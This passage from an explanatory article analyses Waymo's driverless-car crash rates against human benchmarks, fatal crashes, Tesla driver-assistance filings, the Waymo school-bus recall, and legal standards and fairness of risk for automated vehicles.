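| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, which covers even minor contacts. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

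*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal, using the first 56.7 million miles. A company's records follow its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the lower number would make it look much worse than it was.

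Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

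Waymo's advantage in a given city depends heavily on the human drivers there. Its own injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A car that drove equally well in both Phoenix and San Francisco would look far better in San Francisco. Some of the spread in human rates may come from differences in how dangerous the streets are, and some may come from how each police force records injuries.

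Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Many simulator scores ignore collisions from behind, so a team that relied on those scores could overlook the largest remaining category.

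The comparison has gaps. The data include little or no driving in snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages. The comparison also pools every software version since the service began, so a new fault would be hard to notice in a total dominated by miles driven on older versions.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in these cities before July 2026. In January 2025, a fast-moving car hit vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website about robot liability, calls this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside.

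The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal record of it. An empty Waymo with its indicator on was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian on the pavement. A motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the next lane, where a passenger car struck him. The car's driver fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).

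A third death followed in August 2026 in Dallas, which Waymo's published comparison does not cover. Police said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be far below the national figure of 1.10 or more than twice as high. The national figure also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so it is somewhat too low to compare with a single fleet's rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

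The evidence on serious injuries is stronger. Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. A rough calculation that treats the human figure as exact puts the true reduction between 85% and 99%. But the category includes deaths, so the two fatal crashes should be among the three. Three crashes are also too few to show whether Waymo's crashes are more or less severe than human drivers'.

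None of the three deaths appears to have resulted from a driving error by Waymo's software. But excluding such crashes would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers whom someone else hit.

### Outside checks and criticisms

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars and kept the 22% that they judged a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

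This check supports Waymo's claim with a different measure, but it isn't fully independent because the mileage came from Waymo. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other operators because those companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to.

ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the human baseline includes very old cars without modern safety technology. Insurance data suggest that this explains little of the difference. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

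Others point out that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the count of injury crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer for collisions between vehicles, but it doesn't show how well the car protects its passengers.

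Empty miles also matter because a taxi may drive two miles for each mile of human driving it replaces. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, two million taxi miles would produce 1.34 crashes, still well below the 3.77 expected from the million miles of human driving they replace. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the taxi adds crash risk without taking a human driver off the road.

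This is one reason why fewer crashes per mile may not make a city safer. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27, while Waymo was expanding there. (It gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but its counts give 0.4%.) City totals also depend on how much people drive, street design and policing, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than the cars around them. But they are a fair test of the broader claim that driverless taxis are already reducing harm across a city, and San Francisco's totals so far don't support it.

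### Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance

Waymo's figures are for cars with no human driver. Tesla's Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the one ahead. Tesla also offers private owners more capable software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both systems require a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, so their crash records reflect the combined performance of the software and its supervisor.

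Suppose that every 10,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a crash, and drivers catch 99 out of 100 of these errors. The cars then crash once per million miles, a respectable rate, but without supervision they would crash a hundred times as often. Uber's car in the 2018 Tempe crash also had a human supervisor, but she was not watching the road.

NHTSA's order also requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes in these filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). They also question how much the public can learn from the filings, because they are redacted.

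The system may have been engaged during a crash without causing it. The driver may have been pressing the accelerator, or another vehicle may have made the collision unavoidable. In the federal record of the 2025 motorcycle crash, the day and street names are withheld, but the narrative describes what each vehicle did. If the narrative and software version are withheld, readers cannot tell whether the software missed a hazard or whether a later update fixed the problem.

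The filings also lack the distance driven with each system on, so nobody can calculate a death rate from them. Even with that distance, a comparison with average driving would be unfair, because owners choose when to use the software. They may use it mostly on motorways in good weather, where human drivers also have few crashes per mile. Comparing a count of deaths in Teslas with Waymo's rates therefore cannot show which is safer. The filings are more useful for finding cases that investigators should examine in full.

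### A repair that may not have worked

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a test of whether a company can correct a fault it has found. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cause was a conflict between two of the software's aims: staying still for a school bus, and not getting in the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and made it move off to clear the way.

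Engineers had built in the second aim earlier, but according to the report it caused this behaviour only after the prediction software changed. A test of the bus rule alone with the old predictions would have missed the fault. The repair stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed new software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

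There were already signs that the problem had continued after the update. NHTSA noted in a message to Waymo that Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reported that the last of these incidents was on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update.

A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The account is preliminary, but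 it suggests that changing the priority between the two aims could not have prevented this incident, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works. The agency says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, and it will look for their causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

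The cars did not necessarily get worse just because most of the incidents came after the repair. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the seven school months after it. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4. The number of miles driven near school buses may also have changed. To judge the repair, an outsider would need the date and cause of each incident, as well as the mileage. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator marked even the total as confidential.

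Waymo told reporters that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone has to record a violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for much of the summer. Even a lower rate of violations would not by itself make the repair adequate. The repair was meant to keep the car stationary until the bus had finished its stop, so every later incident from the same cause is a failure of the repair.

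### Why crashes rarely lead back to a reward

The recall report is unusually informative about how one aim overrode another. But it does not state whether engineers wrote the priority as a rule, gave it a weight in a planner's cost function or trained it into a network. Each would need a different repair and different tests afterwards.

Companies seldom publish their training objectives, including the size of any crash penalty, the discount factor and the data the car learns to imitate. Investigators may therefore know what a car did but not whether its reward favoured that behaviour, the policy had failed to learn or another component gave it bad information. Even with the reward function, they would need to replay the situation and compare the return from the actual drive with the return from a better one.

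This limits what we can learn about reward design from fatal crashes. The poor rewards in published research show that designers can make serious mistakes, but they don't show that the same mistakes caused any particular death. Companies could help by giving investigators confidential access to the training objective and the software version after a serious crash.

### What the law asks for

Waymo does not present its crash rates as proof that its cars are safe enough. It makes that decision before each release, using its own acceptance criteria. The rules that governments have adopted set the standard in several ways:

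| Rule | Status | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 | Safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall |
| UN regulations on automated driving systems | Approved in June 2026 | Common safety requirements; the January draft asked for no unreasonable risk and at least the level of a competent and careful human driver |
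| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable |
| US federal vehicle safety law | In force | Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |

"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than "average", because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. If we remove those deaths and assume that drunk drivers drive few of the total miles, the human rate falls from 1.10 to about 0.77, and the distance a fleet must drive without a death rises from 272 to about 389 million miles.

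Measuring cars against the stricter standard is harder still. In simulation, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers on real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Its published crash rates therefore show that its cars crash less often than the average driver in its cities, which is not quite the standard in the British Act.

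One solution is to define the careful driver as a formula. Regulation 157 includes a model driver for cases in which another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before the brakes come on. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should too. This gives engineers a clear test, but only for situations someone has modelled. It doesn't cover school buses or how much room to leave a cyclist.

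The British Act sets a standard for the cars and a requirement for the roads as a whole, and it also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. These requirements can lead to different verdicts. When the Waymo passed the bus that morning in Austin, five other vehicles did the same, so it drove no worse than most of the traffic around it, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

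The American approach relies more on acting after a fault appears. This lets new services start sooner and regulators learn from real driving, but the public bears the risk while a fault goes unnoticed. In the school-bus case, more than a year after the first known incident, the regulator was still asking whether the repair had worked.

### When the total falls but some people lose

Suppose automated cars replaced human drivers in a city and serious injuries changed as follows. The numbers are invented.

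| Road users | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 25 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The cars would easily beat the average human driver, and delaying them would leave 50 more people seriously injured each year. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

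Cyclists would have reason to object, because they would face 50% more injuries so that other people could travel more safely, and many of them might never use the cars. The German ethics commission's reasoning about fair division of risk implies that a program that reduces total injuries is easier to justify if it lowers the risk for everyone, which this one does not.

There are also usually options between accepting these numbers and banning the cars. The company could have the cars slow down near cyclists, leave more room when passing or avoid certain streets until the software improves. If that adds a minute to each trip, the lower total is a poor reason to accept the extra injuries to cyclists. The case is harder if every fix would injure more people elsewhere. Even then, a public authority that can hear from cyclists should decide, since the company gains from a quick launch.

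Waymo's data show no such loss for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, all of whom had far fewer injury crashes than expected. But these categories do not separate children from adults, or streets near schools from other streets. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. One crash does not show that children are at greater risk, but the published totals cannot rule it out.

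Regulators could require that total injuries fall and that no major group of road users suffers more injuries than before. Such a requirement is practical for injuries but not for deaths. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, a fleet would have an injury crash with a cyclist about once every 4 million miles, so 12.5 million miles without one would be enough to show an improvement. About 1,100 cyclists die on US roads each year, so showing an improvement in deaths would take roughly 9 billion miles without one. A standard that protects each group would therefore have to rely on injuries and close passes, because evidence from deaths would take much longer to gather.
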